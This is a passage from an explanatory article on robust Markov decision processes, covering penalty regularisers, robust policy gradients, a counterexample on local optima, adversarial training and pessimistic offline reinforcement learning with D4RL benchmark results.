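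Programmers were already adding such terms, called regularisers, to make learning agents explore more. The best known is an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictability. Derman and colleagues prove that a penalty on the policy alone corresponds to uncertainty about rewards, while uncertainty about transitions requires a penalty that also depends on the value function (hence "twice regularized"). For entropy the match is loose, because the corresponding set of rewards changes with the policy instead of being fixed in advance. An entropy bonus therefore lacks the usual robustness guarantee.

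The penalty adds little computation. On random problems with 100 states and 20 actions, Kumar, Levy and colleagues found that robust value iteration with separate L1 balls took 1.4 times as long as ordinary value iteration. With shared budgets, it took 1.1 times as long for L1 and 2.1 times as long for L2. A general linear-programming solver took 16,714 times as long as ordinary value iteration for the separate balls. Derman and colleagues evaluated one policy on a 25-cell grid in 0.02 seconds, compared with 54.8 seconds using a general solver and 0.008 seconds with a known model.

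Those large ratios overstate the penalty's speed advantage, because an L1 ball doesn't require a general solver. A fairer comparison is with the specialised exact method that Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann timed in 2018, which was about 15 times as slow as an ordinary update. The penalty is thus roughly ten times as fast as the exact method, but the exact method never produces a negative probability.

### Small steps instead of jumps

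The greedy step assumes that the agent can change its action in one state without affecting any other. An agent that uses a neural network can't do this, because the same weights determine its action in every state. Policy-gradient methods instead make a small change to the weights in the direction that raises the return fastest.

For a known model, moving a little probability from action b to action a in state s raises the return in proportion to

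d(s) × [ q(s,a) − q(s,b) ],

where d(s) is the discounted number of visits to s and q(s,a) is the score of taking a once and then following the current policy. The robust version uses the same formula, with the visits and scores computed under a worst model for the current policy.

When the manufacturer spends nothing, starts in state 1 and allows a margin of 0.1 on every row, its worst model gives 4.07 visits to state 1 and 5.93 to state 2. In both states, spending scores 0.67 more than not spending under that model. Moving 0.1 of probability to advertising in state 1 raises the guaranteed return from 6.59 to 6.87, while moving 0.1 to research in state 2 raises it to 6.98. The gradient is therefore larger for research. The robust greedy step would have switched both actions completely and raised the return to 13.30 immediately.

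Each step needs a worst model, and finding it usually takes an inner loop. For balls within the range where the penalty formula is exact, Kumar, Derman and colleagues avoid the loop because the worst model shifts every row in the same direction. The number of visits to each state under the worst model can then be calculated by adding a correction to the number under the nominal model. For example, when the manufacturer advertises and does research, it visits state 1 8.02 times under the nominal model, and the correction for the worst model is −0.99. In tests on random problems with 500 states and 50 actions, their robust gradient took 1.3 times as long to compute as an ordinary one. With a linear-programming solver, it took 925 times as long for separate balls and 5,343 times as long for shared ones. Estimating the correction from samples is harder because it involves starting the process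 from a "distribution" with negative weight on the bad states, and they have no unbiased way to do that.

For other convex sets, Wang, Xu and colleagues also run gradient steps on the transition probabilities. As in partial policy iteration, the inner loop can be solved roughly at first, with a tolerance that shrinks each round. To handle many states, they describe the adversary's model with a limited number of parameters. One version has the same exponential form as the worst row in a Kullback-Leibler ball, and another uses mixtures of Gaussians for continuous states.

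### A policy that no small step improves

Small steps can get stuck at a policy that beats all its neighbours but is not the best. Ordinary decision processes do not have this problem if every state has a positive chance of being the start. Several papers claimed the same for robust problems with any closed ambiguity set. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that this is false. (Kitamura's own 2025 paper was one of those that made the claim.)

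The counterexample has states X, Y and C, two actions and two models. The only reward is −1, on leaving C. The agent starts in X or Y with probability 0.45 each and in C with probability 0.1. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

- Under the first model, the first action always leads to X. The second action leads from X to C but leaves an agent in Y where it is, and C leads to Y.
- Under the second model, X and Y swap roles.

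An agent that always takes the first action receives a negative reward only if it starts in C, so its return is −0.1 under both models. An agent that always takes the second action has a worst-case return of −0.505.

Suppose the second agent takes the first action in X with a small probability. Under the first model, this keeps the agent in X longer and delays its visit to C, which gains 0.04 per unit of probability. Under the second model, the agent could have waited safely in X, but the first action sends it to Y, where the second action takes it to C. This loses 7.33 per unit of probability. Trying the first action in Y has the same effects with the two models swapped, and trying it in both states loses under both models. Every small change therefore lowers the guarantee, so a gradient method that starts from this policy stays close to it, even though switching completely to the first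 action in both states would be the best change.

This affects Li, Kuhn and Sutter's method for linked sets from the previous section. Kitamura and colleagues list its guarantee of global optimality among the results that relied on the false claim. The set in the counterexample contains two models but not their averages, so the counterexample does not by itself show whether the claim holds for convex sets. But the sufficient conditions that Kitamura and colleagues prove do not cover convex linked sets in general either.

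They also prove that, for a finite list of models, finding even a nearly best stationary policy is NP-hard. At γ = 0.9, with costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total cost cannot exceed 10, and the problem is NP-hard for any tolerance below 3.6. Wang, Xu and colleagues state a theorem on fast convergence for every closed set, but it cannot hold in that generality unless P equals NP. The same hardness applies to sets with separate ambiguity for each action if the agent must also guard against several cost functions, as an agent with safety constraints must.

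Gradient methods do have a guarantee when a single worst model for the current policy gives every action its lowest score, including actions the policy never takes. State-action-rectangular sets and the factor sets of Goyal and Grand-Clement meet this condition. The bound on the number of steps then grows like 1/ε⁴, but its other factors are so large that it is a poor guide to typical speed. For 20 states, five actions, a uniform start and γ = 0.9, these factors multiply to about 4 × 10²⁸, whereas robust policy iteration needs at most 1,760 rounds on a problem of that size.

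For state-rectangular sets, Kitamura and colleagues call the question open and conjecture that the guarantee holds. The literature does not yet reflect their assessment. Two months later, *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still listed earlier proofs of a closely related property for state-rectangular sets and even for linked sets.

### Opponents made of neural networks

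When the states and the range of models are continuous, computing even one exact minimum may be infeasible. *ADARL* (2025) observes that most methods assume this inner problem is easy, which is reasonable only for small sets. In practice, designers often train a second network as the adversary.

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) traces this approach through robust adversarial reinforcement learning (2017), in which the opponent pushes a simulated robot with external forces. In M2TD3 (2022), the value network takes the transition model as an extra input, so the adversary can follow the network's gradient towards worse models. Domain randomisation, which trains on models drawn at random, is a popular alternative, but it optimises the average instead of the worst case.

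*UACER* (2025) trains against an opponent that applies external forces in four simulated tasks, including a running walker and a hopping robot. It tunes the opponent's strength separately for each task and caps it so that training does not collapse. The cap is in effect the ambiguity set, and it reflects what the learner can withstand rather than any uncertainty about the robot's dynamics.

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) bases its training scheme on the fact that, for rectangular sets, a stationary policy and a stationary worst model together solve the max-min problem. Training two networks may still fail to find this pair. Zouitine and colleagues warn that gradient-based adversarial training can settle at points where neither the policy nor the model can be improved locally but which do not solve the max-min problem.

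Their own method avoids the simultaneous contest between policy and model by adding worst models to a list one at a time and solving an ordinary single-model problem for each. It scores each action by its lowest optimal value over the models found so far. This score can be too high, because each optimal value assumes that the agent will afterwards act as if it knew the model. The scores fall as the list grows and converge, but not necessarily to the true worst-case values.

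### Learning from old records

In offline learning, an agent has a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. A network may mistakenly give a high value to an action that the records hardly cover. Many methods guard against this with pessimism. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, pushes down the values of actions outside the data. Other methods subtract a penalty where the predictions of several learned models differ. This penalty looks much like the ball formula with a larger radius for less familiar actions.

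Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, use the minimum itself. They train several neural networks on the same records to predict the next state and reward, and treat this ensemble as the ambiguity set. For each state and action, they use the network whose prediction gives the lowest score. The new policy is the old one reweighted,

π(s,a) ∝ μ(s,a) e^(Q(s,a)/α),

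where μ is the old policy, Q is the worst-case score and α controls the size of the step. With α = 1, an even mix of actions that score 7.26 and 6.59 becomes 66% and 34%. As α shrinks, the update approaches the greedy step.

The proof that no round lowers the worst-case return starts from the objective. Each round maximises the worst-case return minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Keeping the old policy incurs no penalty, so the best penalised return is at least the old worst-case return. The penalty is never negative, so the new policy's worst-case return is at least as high as its penalised return. The proof doesn't use rectangularity, but it requires an exact solution to the penalised max-min problem in every round.

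Lin and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of records from simulated robots, using 18 data sets and four training runs on each. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 89.1 |
| PMDB, which targets a percentile instead of the minimum | 88.2 |
| CQL | 73.7 |
| RAMBO, which trains an adversarial model | 68.0 |
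| MOReL, an earlier ensemble method | 65.1 |

Lin and colleagues' method has a small and uneven lead over PMDB. It did better on 11 of the 18 data sets, mostly for the hopping and walking robots, but worse on five of the six for the third robot, HalfCheetah. Another experiment gives clearer evidence that pessimism helps, at least for this method. When Lin and colleagues picked a network at random instead of the most pessimistic one, the score fell on every data set, by a median of about 10% and in one case by 72%. The scores also varied more between runs, up to 34 times as much.

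However, the worst-case values that the program computes are no longer a guarantee. A minimum over a few networks can be too high because it misses worse models, and it offers no protection if all the networks make the same mistake. Choosing a network separately for each state and action can make the value too low, since it lets the adversary combine one network's row with another's as if their errors were independent. The value network adds errors in both directions. (Lin and colleagues cap its output at 1/(1 − γ) to stop it from overestimating early in training.) The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the policy's true return, and it has no confidence level, because nothing ensures that the true dynamics lie near any member of the ensemble.

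The benchmark can't fill that gap because it tests each finished policy in the simulator that produced the records. A high score shows that pessimism copes well with limited data when the robot stays the same. The scores do not measure how the policy would do with a heavier leg or a slippery floor.
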